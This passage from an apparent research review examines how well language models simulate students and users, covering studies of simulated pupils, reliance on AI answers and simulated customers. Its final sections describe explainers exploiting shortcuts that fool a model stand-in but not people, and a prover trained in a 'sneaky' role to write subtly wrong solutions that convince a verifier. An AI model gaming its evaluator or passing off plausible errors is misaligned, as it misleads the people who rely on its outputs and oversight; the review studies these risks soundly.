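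Models can break the limits on what their character knows even when they understand those limits. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested models playing characters who couldn't hear a remark or didn't speak the language it was in. In most replies, open-weight models used information their character could not have had, although most of the models could correctly identify what the character perceived.

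Results are similar on school and professional exams. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models on questions whose difficulty for real students was known. Questions that people found hard were often trivial for the models, and largely remained so when the prompt asked for a weak student's answers.

### Does it matter which explanation the simulated pupil reads?

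Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether simulated pupils respond to the content of an explanation. A language model plays a pupil who has given a wrong answer because of some misconception. It then gets one of three kinds of feedback:

- **Targeted** feedback addresses the misconception behind the answer. For ½ + ¼ = 2/6, it would say that the pupil needs a common denominator.
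- **Misaligned** feedback addresses a different but plausible misconception, such as one about multiplication.
- **Generic** feedback only says that the answer is wrong and asks the pupil to try again.

Write $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ for the share of cases in which the simulated pupil switches to the correct answer after each kind. The Selective Flip Score is

$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G).$$

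This score would be 1 for a pupil who always corrects the answer after targeted feedback and never otherwise, and 0 for a pupil who corrects it equally often whatever the feedback. For Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic problems, the score is 0.91 − (0.89 + 0.73)/2 = 0.10.

| Model, on arithmetic problems | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
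| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

Across seven models, two sets of mathematics questions and two prompts, the score never exceeded 0.14, and for the five models outside the Llama family it never exceeded 0.02. One prompt explicitly encouraged the model to consider whether the feedback was relevant to its reasoning, but this made little difference.

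Even Llama's 0.10 is mostly not a response to the right content. The score can be rewritten as

$$\text{SFS} = (F_T - F_M) + \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M - F_G).$$

The first part of the score measures whether it matters which misconception the feedback addresses, and the second measures whether detailed feedback works better than a bare "wrong". Llama 3.3 70B scores 0.02 on the first part and 0.08 on the second, so four-fifths of its score comes from the second.

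When Do and colleagues first asked the models to explain the wrong answer, several of the stronger ones gave reasoning that fitted the misconception well, then dropped it as soon as they got feedback. This makes it less likely that the models failed only because the prompt gave them the wrong answer without the misconception behind it. One Qwen model received misaligned feedback but corrected its answer by reasoning that absolute values can't be negative. Only the targeted feedback made that point, so the model had evidently solved the problem itself.

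Researchers can't use a simulated learner like this to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Llama 3.3 70B always started from a wrong answer, and it corrected 73% of these answers after a "Try again" message that explained nothing. A researcher who counted corrections would conclude that this message had raised accuracy by 73 points. The right explanation would appear only 2 points better than one about a different mistake, and reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 3,500 answers per explanation. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, also warns that a simulated student who solves too much can make weak teaching look successful.

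### What a high score would show

Training can raise the score a lot. Do and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write demonstrations in which the pupil corrects the answer after targeted feedback but otherwise keeps it, objects or gets confused. Fine-tuning on these raised Qwen3 4B's score by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and 0.250 on the set from the learning platform Eedi. Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.447 and 0.090. Reinforcement learning that directly rewarded a higher score usually raised the score further, and much of the improvement carried over when a model trained on one set was tested on the other.

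But the researchers chose the behaviour that the score rewards, and language models wrote both the demonstrations and the feedback. No real pupils received the three kinds of feedback, so nobody knows what they would score, though it is unlikely to be near 1. Some pupils who are told only that they are wrong will notice a careless mistake, and on a question with four options, a pupil who guesses again among the other three will be right a third of the time. Other pupils will read a good explanation and still not understand it.

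Suppose real pupils corrected 50% of their answers after targeted feedback, 25% after misaligned feedback and 35% after generic feedback. Their score would be 0.20. A simulator that scored 0.56 would exaggerate how much the right explanation helps, and one that scored 0.20 would be more realistic. A high score therefore doesn't show that a simulator matches real pupils. A low score is more informative, because it is hard to believe that any group of struggling pupils would correct 94% of their mistakes after advice about a different mistake.

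### Comparing simulated pupils with real ones

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly compares messages written by models with those written by real pupils, using about 1,900 online chats between human tutors and middle-school pupils working on mathematics problems. At each point in a chat, a model reads the real conversation so far and writes its own version of the pupil's next message.

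There are seven measures of how closely a simulated pupil's message matches the real pupil's. Three are whether the two messages do the same kind of thing (such as answering or asking for information), whether they are both right or both wrong, and, when the real pupil made a mistake, whether the simulated pupil made the same one. Two more compare the messages' meaning and wording. The sixth compares how much each message changes a model's estimate of what the pupil has mastered. The last is how likely the tutor's real next message would be after the simulated one.

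| How the pupil was simulated | Same kind of message | Same correctness | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to act as a student | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1, with a similar chat as an example | 50.9% | 59.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning about how to sound like a student | 57.6% | 58.7% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on real chats | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.6% |
| The same model, trained further on the seven measures | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% |
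| GPT-4.1, given a summary of the pupil's behaviour in this chat | 51.0% | 67.6% | 18.7% |

Prompted models do slightly better than fine-tuned ones on correctness, but only because they mostly give right answers, as the real pupils did. GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt reproduced about one in 45 of the pupils' mistakes. Even when it was given a summary of how the pupil behaved in the chat it was simulating, it missed more than four in five.

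Fine-tuning made the model's messages much more like a pupil's in form. Real pupils wrote about four words per message, the model with the example chat wrote eleven, and the fine-tuned model with further training wrote two. But the fine-tuned model still reproduced less than a tenth of the pupils' mistakes, and further training slightly lowered that share. Three people who had taught or tutored mathematics checked a sample and found a similar pattern, with matching mistakes in 4% of cases for the simple prompt and 6% for the fine-tuned model.

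No simulator could score 100%, because the same pupil might make a different mistake on another day. Scarlatos and colleagues don't know the highest possible score. One way to estimate it would be to see how often two pupils at the same level make the same mistake at the same step.

Scores are much higher on the measure based on estimated knowledge, at 0.81 for the simple prompt and 0.88 for the fine-tuned model with further training. But this measure sorts each change in knowledge into one of five equally common bands, from the largest fall to the largest rise, and gives partial credit for near misses, so choosing bands at random would score 0.60 and always choosing the middle one would score 0.70. The measure also relies on a model's estimate of what pupils learned, which was not checked against a later test.

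### StudentSim

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most ambitious attempt so far, trains a separate simulator for each learner. It first trains a small Qwen model on the pooled records of many learners, then continues training it on one person's records. It does this for 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write in English and 15 mathematics students.

Behavioural fidelity, one of the two measures, is how well the simulator reproduces what a particular person really did. In chess, StudentSim predicted 51.5% of each player's moves. Maia2, a program trained to play like people of a given rating, predicted 45.4%, and GPT-5.4 predicted 23.2%. The comparison with Maia2 is more informative, because StudentSim's prompt included Maia2's list of likely moves and GPT-5.4's didn't. In mathematics, StudentSim picked the student's own answer from four options 63.8% of the time, compared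 with 61.2% for GPT-5.4. With 66 questions for each of 15 students, that difference is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 2 points.

The other measure, guidance responsiveness, is how often the simulator reaches the correct answer after seeing a problem, the person's wrong answer and a tutor's guidance. In mathematics, StudentSim scored 91.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.0%. The measure doesn't compare the simulator's new answer with what the real student did next, which a test of explanations would need to do. In chess and mathematics, that comparison was impossible because language models wrote the guidance afterwards and the students never saw it.

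A simulator that solved every problem regardless of the guidance would therefore score 100%. If real students would have reached the right answer 70% of the time, GPT-5.4 would be the more realistic simulator in mathematics despite its lower score. The training examples also always end with the correct answer, which trains the simulator to succeed after guidance. Yang and colleagues say that controlled studies would be needed to find out how closely the measure tracks real students. A simple first step would be to test the simulators with Do and colleagues' misaligned and generic feedback, which would show whether they respond to the content of the guidance at all.

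### Ways to limit what a model knows

The simplest alternative is to use a weaker model. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had ten open models play classes of American pupils answering 631 multiple-choice questions from a national mathematics assessment. It compared the share of simulated pupils who got each question right with the share of real pupils who did. For a combination of three Gemma models, the correlations between the two were 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for grades 4, 8 and 12.

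One study concludes that models that are worse at mathematics simulate pupils better, but the type of model seems to matter at least as much. When they answered as themselves, Llama 3.1 8B got 81% of the questions right and Gemma 3 27B got 83%, yet Llama's correlations with real pupils were about 0.43 and Gemma's were above 0.70. Qwen3 4B got 93% right, and its correlations were still higher than Llama's, at about 0.60.

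The simulated pupils also made different mistakes from real ones. Their most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. Acquaye and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 20% to 25%, but that figure counts the correct option as a possible choice. Choosing at random among only the wrong options would match on 33% of four-option questions and 25% of five-option ones, so some models did hardly better than guessing. These models could help a test writer find hard questions, but they would be much less useful for choosing an explanation, which has to address the mistake pupils actually make.

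Another approach removes knowledge from a capable model. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, started with Mistral 7B, which answered about 85% of a set of Python questions correctly. They trained it to forget 16 programming topics. Its accuracy on new questions about those topics fell to around 75% after the mildest training and below 50% after the strongest. Further training on a coach's explanations restored some of what it had lost.

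Training a model on plausible wrong answers in place of correct ones brings it closer to real ignorance than acting does, but the model may still not resemble a beginner. It may have learned to avoid the right answers without losing the ideas behind them. The paper's abstract describes the result as more novice-like than prompting, yet the paper lists a comparison with prompting as future work. It also doesn't compare the model with human beginners, who might find different topics hard and recover at a different speed.

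Withholding information from the prompt is more dependable than asking a model to ignore it, provided the model hasn't learned the information elsewhere. Chen and colleagues' invented furniture prices and the fictional biographies in Wang and colleagues' memory tests met this condition. A researcher could do the same with an unpublished document or the rules of a made-up game. Researchers can withhold facts this way, but not skills the model already has, such as adding fractions.

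*HACHIMI-II* (2026) asks the model to predict what a particular learner will do next instead of acting as that learner. The argument is that a predictor can use its knowledge, because it has to know the right solution to judge where the learner will depart from it. That makes sense, but prediction isn't always easier. When Li, Chen and colleagues asked models how difficult questions were for students, their estimates had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the real difficulty. In Acquaye and colleagues' study, direct predictions of how many pupils would get a question right were almost unrelated to the real figures, and role-play did much better. *HACHIMI-II*'s approach could still work, because it predicts one learner's next step instead of an average over thousands.

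Comparisons with real people support fine-tuning on pupils' records more than any other method, but mainly for simulating what pupils say and do, and much less for simulating how an explanation changes their answers. To learn the effect of explanations, a model needs records of pupils who answered a question, read an explanation and answered again. Scarlatos and colleagues' chats contain real replies to real tutors, but tutors adapt their hints to the pupil, so a hint that often precedes a wrong answer may just be one that tutors give to struggling pupils. To separate a hint's effect from the tutor's reason for giving it, researchers could randomly give pupils a relevant explanation, an irrelevant one or none, fine-tune a model on some of the results, and test whether it predicts pupils' gains from explanations it hasn't seen.

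## Do simulated users rely on AI answers and complete tasks as people do?

Someone who asks an AI system a question can accept the answer without learning anything from the explanation. Reliance is the decision to accept the answer, and an explanation can make that decision better or worse. Simulated users often reproduce the broad pattern of people's reliance, such as trusting confident answers more than hesitant ones. They are much worse at reproducing how often people accept an answer, and some catch mistakes that people miss.

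People's decision accuracy depends on which AI answers they accept, as well as how many. Suppose an AI answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, and two groups of people each accept 70 of its answers. On the other 30 questions, both groups work out the answer themselves and get 60% right. If the first group accepts 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones, it ends up with 78 correct. If the second accepts 49 right and 21 wrong, it ends up with 67. A simulated user therefore has to accept the same answers as people, not just the same number.

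### Accepting an answer before seeing it

Wang and Hu tested reliance by repeating Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues' Rel-A.I. experiment with language models in place of its 50 human participants. Participants saw a question and only the start of an AI's answer, with a phrase like "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's". They chose whether to use the AI's full answer or look up the answer themselves. The 90 questions covered five subjects and the phrases expressed three levels of certainty, so the models had 15 reliance rates to reproduce, one for each combination of subject and certainty level.

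Here are six of them, with results for two of the models. Each model's rate is the probability it gave to the option of relying on the AI, averaged over both orders of the two options.

| Subject and wording | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics, certain | 90.1% | 43.2% | 55.2% |
| College mathematics, "I think" | 58.5% | 35.0% | 48.8% |
| College mathematics, unsure | 14.6% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
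| Law, certain | 83.3% | 33.4% | 1.8% |
| Law, "I think" | 49.6% | 23.7% | 0.3% |
| Law, unsure | 7.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |

Mistral Small came closest to people but still missed their rates by 22.5 points on average, compared with 27.2 for using people's overall average in every condition. Mistral Small also missed the differences between subjects by 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for predicting no difference and about 3.5 for a second human sample.

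Qwen 72B ranked the 15 conditions well, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but its errors were larger, at 30.9 points for the rates and 19.6 points for the differences between subjects. Ranking every confident answer above every "I think" answer, and every "I think" answer above every unsure one, gives a higher correlation of 0.94. A developer who trusted Qwen 72B would conclude that people almost never accept a confident legal answer from an AI, when they actually accept more than four out of five.

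Giving the simulated participants different personalities didn't solve the problem. Wang and Hu wrote eight descriptions that varied in traits such as how often the person checks answers. The small model Phi 3.5 mini then missed people's rates by 20.0 points instead of 37.8, but its error on the differences between subjects grew from 10.3 points to 17.2.

This is one small experiment with older open models, none larger than 72 billion parameters. The published human data contain only the 15 rates, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which phrase went with which question. Only 8 of the 30 differences between subjects are clearly more than noise, so the human data are a poor test of whether a model reproduces them. The effect of wording is much clearer. People's reliance fell by 77 points between the most and least confident phrases, while Mistral Small's fell by only 32.

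### Disputing mistakes that people let pass

Newer models don't necessarily behave more like people. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations in which the user had stated a position and the assistant had agreed or disagreed with it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna then wrote its own version of the user's next message. Another model labelled each message by whether the user pushed back, meaning they doubted or rejected the assistant's reply or insisted on their own view.

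Across 1,777 conversations, real users pushed back after 20.5% of disagreements and 8.2% of agreements. Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. What mattered to Luna was whether the assistant was right:

| The assistant's reply | Real users pushed back | GPT-6 Luna pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the user, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Disagrees with the user, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
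| Agrees with the user, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Agrees with the user, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The last row is the strangest because Luna often corrected the mistaken belief it was supposed to hold, even when the assistant had endorsed it. In one conversation, the user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna explained why it fails.

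A simulated user like this would make misleading explanations look less harmful than they are. When a wrong answer comes with a persuasive rationale, a person may accept it, while the simulated user may reject it because the model can already answer correctly. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted about half of an AI's wrong answers to exam problems.

The comparison by correctness wasn't planned in advance, and the model that judged correctness belongs to the same family as Luna. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 144 of the disagreements, real users also pushed back more often against incorrect replies than correct ones (27% vs. 14%), though the difference was still larger for Luna (50% vs. 25%). The assistant's replies weren't randomly assigned, so the conversations in which it disagreed may have differed from the rest in other ways.

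Some other simulators responded to disagreement more like real users. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of disagreements and 23.6% of agreements, a difference of about 20 percentage points, compared with 12 for real users in the same conversations. But overall it pushed back more than twice as often as the real users did.

Huang tried two remedies on Luna. Showing it real users' replies from similar conversations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but Luna still didn't push back more when the assistant disagreed than when it agreed. The second remedy was an instruction to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. This restored a realistic difference in pushback between disagreement and agreement (12 points, compared with 10 for people). But Luna still disputed 52% of the assistant's incorrect disagreements, compared with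 54% before, so the instruction changed how Luna reacted to agreement more than it limited the knowledge Luna used.

### Which conclusions survive when models replace people

The headline experiment by Hoq and Weninger provides a test of whether a researcher with only the simulated data would reach the same conclusions as one with data from people. All three models reproduced the main conclusion, that an AI system's verdicts lead people to rate headlines as more accurate, although Llama greatly exaggerated the effect. The models reproduced three other results less consistently.

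| Result in people | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines that favour a person's own side seem more accurate than those favouring the other side, by 0.5 points out of 10 | Yes, 86% of the human gap | Yes, 36% | No gap |
| The effect of the verdicts varies slightly with political affiliation (partial η² of 0.002) | Hardly any variation | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| The verdicts shift some headlines' ratings more than others | Correlation with people's shifts 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

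Someone using GPT-5.2 to simulate users would have reached most of the right conclusions. With Gemma, they would have overestimated how much the effect of AI feedback depends on politics, and with Llama, they would have wrongly concluded that political alignment doesn't affect how accurate headlines seem.

The correlations in the last row are easier to achieve than they seem, because a model could reproduce much of the pattern just by raising or lowering its rating to match the verdict, which ranged from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate". The ratings also measure perceived accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether the models rely on good and bad advice in the same proportions as people do.

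### Completing a whole task

A customer changing an order through an AI agent repeatedly decides what to tell it and when to object. τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks, usually has a language model play the customer. A program then checks whether the agent left the shop's or airline's database in the correct state.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the agent fixed (GPT-4o) and changed the simulated customer. Across 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Two researchers using different simulators could easily mistake this 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

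They then had roughly 340 people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from ones that always failed in five simulated runs to ones that always succeeded. To compare people with simulated customers, they used a weighted average of the gaps at each level:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}}\big|$$

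Here $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations. ECE stands for expected calibration error.

For American participants, the error was 15.1 points. The overall averages understate this error, since the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with these participants and 50% with simulated customers. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks that always failed in simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

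The way the team selected tasks probably explains part of the first gap. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some "impossible" tasks would have succeeded in a sixth run. Task selection can't easily explain the second gap. The simulated success rate across the whole benchmark was about 68%, so rerunning the 60% tasks would be more likely to raise their rate than to lower it to 39%.

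The simulated customers also matched some people better than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Every group was compared with the same simulated results, which could not have matched groups with different success rates. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

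The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user alone and 24% to the agent alone. For simulated users, the figures were 40% and 49%. Better explanations might prevent some human errors, such as misunderstandings, so a simulation in which users rarely misunderstand would understate their benefit.

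### Customers who are too easy to help

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 retail and airline tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups of people covered all the tasks, so the simulators' errors can be compared with the variation between groups of people.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. These simulators tended to give complete information early, whereas people left things out and sometimes lost patience. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) likewise found that simulated users disclose more in conversations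 with chatbots and are more easily satisfied.

But a simulator can sound unlike people and still produce similar results. GPT-4o matched people's style less closely than most of the other general-purpose models did, yet it had the lowest calibration error in the paper's main comparison, at 9.6 points. Separate groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points on the same measure. GPT-5.1 had a more human style but an error of 17.2 points. A researcher who chose a simulator for its realistic conversation could therefore get worse estimates of success.

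Changing the prompt to correct the simulators' habits can also backfire. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a new description of how customers behave, based on their findings, and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more humanlike, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

The simulators were too positive in their ratings as well. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by about 55% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. People considered 71% of the conversations that failed the program's check successful. The success rates above come from that check, so they don't show how many customers believed they had got what they wanted.

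Neither study had people try several agents to check whether the simulators ranked those agents correctly. The ranking could be wrong, because an agent that asks good questions has an advantage with customers who leave out their order number, but almost none with customers who give it in their first message.

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, a small study by Gröner and Chiou (2026), compared three versions of an AI system. Simulated and real participants edited AI-written summaries to suit an audience such as children or busy managers. Two versions of the system learned from these edits, and the third did not. In the simulation, both learning versions needed less editing than the third after a single round and then stopped improving. Among people, only one of the learning versions improved significantly between the first summary and the last.

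That result doesn't establish which version is best for people. Gröner and Chiou kept 30 of their 76 recruits, with only 8 to 13 per version, and participants using the version that improved seemed to mostly delete sentences. Deleting is quick, and GPT-4o's simulated editors did little of it. Their revised summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for people's. The amount of editing may therefore reflect effort for people but taste for the simulated editors.

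### Answering questions with an AI's help

People's accuracy with an AI's help is closer to what a test of explanations needs to predict. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured it on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the main study, 650 online workers answered some questions alone and others while chatting with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer.

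The AI's help was useful overall. When people answered a question alone and then chatted with the AI, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right ones to wrong. But the choice of AI mattered much less than the models' own accuracy suggested. GPT-4o's lead over Llama was 25 points when the models answered alone, 9 when people went straight to the AI, and 5 when people tried the question first.

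One reason is that people often leave out a number or ask about something related instead of asking the question they were given. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 wrong answers on questions that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o told the person the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer. A reading agent that receives the full question with the AI's answer would not reproduce this kind of error.

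Chang and colleagues then built a simulator that reads the question, writes messages to the AI, and chooses an answer when it is ready. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on people's conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159, with ten simulated conversations per question. The table compares the simulator's accuracy on each question with people's, leaving out questions with fewer than five human answers.

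| Predictor of people's accuracy | With GPT-4o: correlation | With GPT-4o: average error | With Llama: correlation | With Llama: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI answering alone | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Simulator without fine-tuning | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Simulator fine-tuned on people's conversations | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

Before fine-tuning, the simulator predicted that everyone would answer correctly on far too many questions. Its predictions correlated less with people's accuracy than the AI's accuracy when answering alone did, so simulating the person made the ranking of questions worse. Fine-tuning corrected much of this by training the simulator to reproduce human mistakes. With Llama, though, the fine-tuned simulator's correlation was only slightly higher than the AI's own.

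A simple formula that combines people's accuracy alone with the AI's accuracy alone does about as well as the simulator. Its correlation with people's accuracy was 0.63 when they went straight to the AI and 0.55 when they tried the question first. The comparison somewhat favours the formula, because Chang and colleagues fitted and scored it on the same questions. The formula also needs human answers to every question, which the simulator doesn't.

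None of these correlations shows that the simulator can predict how much people improve with AI compared with working alone. Improvement is harder to predict than accuracy. The AI's own accuracy correlated at about 0.45 with people's accuracy when they used it, but only at about 0.26 with their improvement. Chang and colleagues didn't report the simulator's correlation with improvement. They also didn't report whether it reproduced the drop in GPT-4o's advantage from 25 points to 9 or less, which would have directly tested whether it can compare two kinds of help.

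### Does fine-tuning carry over to new situations?

*ChatBench* tested its simulator on new questions, but the subject areas, the participants' backgrounds and the two AI systems were the same as in training. A new AI system would be a harder and more relevant test, because researchers usually want to evaluate systems that people haven't used yet.

Meshi and Goldman (2026), in *ConvApparel*, describe such a test with clothing recommendations. People shopped with either a helpful AI assistant or one that deliberately misunderstood them. Researchers at Google trained a simulator only on conversations with the helpful assistant, then had it talk to the unhelpful one. The simulator showed more frustration and rejected more recommendations, much as people had. A simulator that was only prompted stayed unnaturally polite and patient. This is encouraging evidence that fine-tuning can teach more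 than a fixed set of replies, but the test measured frustration and rejection rather than accuracy, and it covered only clothing recommendations.

Trained simulators have done less well when moved to a different kind of task. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages to chatbots, and reported that it behaved more like real users than assistant models playing users did. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, an 8-billion-parameter version put nearly twice as many names, order numbers and similar details into each message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Its calibration error was 14.0 points, compared with 9.6 for GPT-4o without such training.

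The agent succeeded less often with UserLM and the three other specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated role instructions rather than to more realistic behaviour. Fine-tuning on ordinary chats may therefore turn simulated customers who are too easy to help into ones who are too confused.

Training on a wider range of conversations and tasks may work better. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations, users' accounts of their thinking, and 13 realistic habits, such as changing requirements along the way. On τ-bench, a GPT-5.5 agent's success rate with purpose-built simulators was within 10.3 points of its rate with human users. With leading general-purpose models simulating the users, its success rate was about 19 to 21 points too high.

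However, the human rate in that comparison is 63.6%, the same figure Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2. If it comes from their study, the human and simulated customers dealt with different agents. If the simulated customers had the stronger agent, that would explain some of the general-purpose models' excess over the human rate, and the specialised simulators that seemed to match people well could have been more difficult customers than people are.

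Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, avoid this problem by using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. Their method, CUE, learns from about 170,000 conversations how people differ from simulated users and from each other. It then writes instructions for a language model to follow, leaving the simulator's weights unchanged. CUE matched the success rates and kinds of failure in 483 human conversations more closely than other ways of describing a user did. It also reduced errors in predicted outcomes on a document-writing task, although most of the conversations it learned from were about customer support.

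In one version of their test, CUE receives the finished human conversation, and the simulator attempts the same task as that person. The conversation could reveal how the task turned out, and Kantharuban and Mueller acknowledge that their safeguards may not remove all of this information. The other version creates users without drawing on the conversation being predicted, which is closer to what a developer needs before testing a new system. The human conversations again come from Zhou and colleagues' study, so it remains unknown whether CUE would match a different group of customers.

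## When explanations are optimised for a model recipient, do people benefit?

Most of the studies so far used a stand-in to measure explanations or AI systems that already existed. Training a teacher to raise the stand-in's score is riskier, because training produces new explanations and reinforces whatever works on the stand-in, including features that do nothing for people. Two experiments from 2024 went on to test people and had encouraging results, but both made it hard for a false argument to succeed. The evidence for tutors trained on simulated pupils is much weaker.

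### How selection can break a good proxy

In this invented example, a teacher can write 1,000 different explanations of the same output:

| Type of explanation | Number | Proxy gain | Human gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 500 | +2 | 0 |
| Partly useful | 300 | +8 | +4 |
| Clear | 190 | +14 | +8 |
| Contains a shortcut that only the stand-in can use | 10 | +20 | 0 |

Across all 1,000 explanations, proxy gain and human gain correlate at 0.93. A validation study that drew 50 explanations at random would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten shortcuts, in which case it would find a perfect correlation. But among the 200 highest-scoring explanations, the ones with the larger proxy gain don't help people at all.

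Suppose the developer generates $n$ explanations at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy gain. The expected human gain is

$$8\,(0.99^n - 0.80^n) + 4\,(0.80^n - 0.50^n).$$

Here $0.99^n$ is the chance that none of the $n$ explanations contains a shortcut, $0.80^n$ is the chance that all are vague or partly useful, and $0.50^n$ is the chance that all are vague.

| Explanations to choose from | Expected proxy gain | Expected human gain |
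|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.3 | +2.7 |
| 4 | +11.4 | +5.8 |
| 16 | +14.7 | +6.7 |
| 64 | +16.8 | +4.2 |
| 256 | +19.5 | +0.6 |

Mild selection more than doubles the human gain, but strong selection eliminates it, even as the proxy gain keeps rising. Reinforcement learning can select far more strongly than this, because every update makes high-scoring explanations more common. Cetin and colleagues' training run scored 128,000 explanations.

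The damage depends on whether such shortcuts exist and whether the explainer learns to use them in training. In Treviso and Martins' experiment it did, and the words it chose worked for its model reader but confused people. Other attempts leave the question open, because training on GEN-U produced a change too small to interpret and *Learning to Scaffold* checked only whether its highlights were plausible.

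### Solutions that a small model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The verifier scored how likely each solution was to be correct, and people then checked solutions too. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth of the computing power of the prover's.

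Each round of training had two steps:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the untrained prover and from provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned to convince the verifier in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it had to write correct solutions. In the "sneaky" role, it had to write incorrect ones that looked right.

For a given problem, let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the batch. Let $a$ be +1 if the solution suits the role and −1 if it doesn't. The prover's reward was

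$$R = \begin{cases} a\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A helpful prover therefore got the −1 penalty even for a correct solution if the verifier found it less convincing than average.

The sneaky role exists to expose the verifier's weaknesses. In one late example, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon covers 400. The sneaky solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875 but is otherwise sound. Because of that error, the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. Solutions like this went into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same trick became less likely to work.

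In the main human test, 75 people had 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and got no feedback. After removing four people who did no better than chance, the team had 15,983 judgements, far more than most of the human studies described earlier. The paper plots people's accuracy without printing the figures, but OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes the main differences:

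| Prover's training | Its own accuracy on the problems | People's accuracy in judging its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting point | Lowest | High |
| Rewarded only for correct answers | Highest | Much lower, with nearly twice as many errors |
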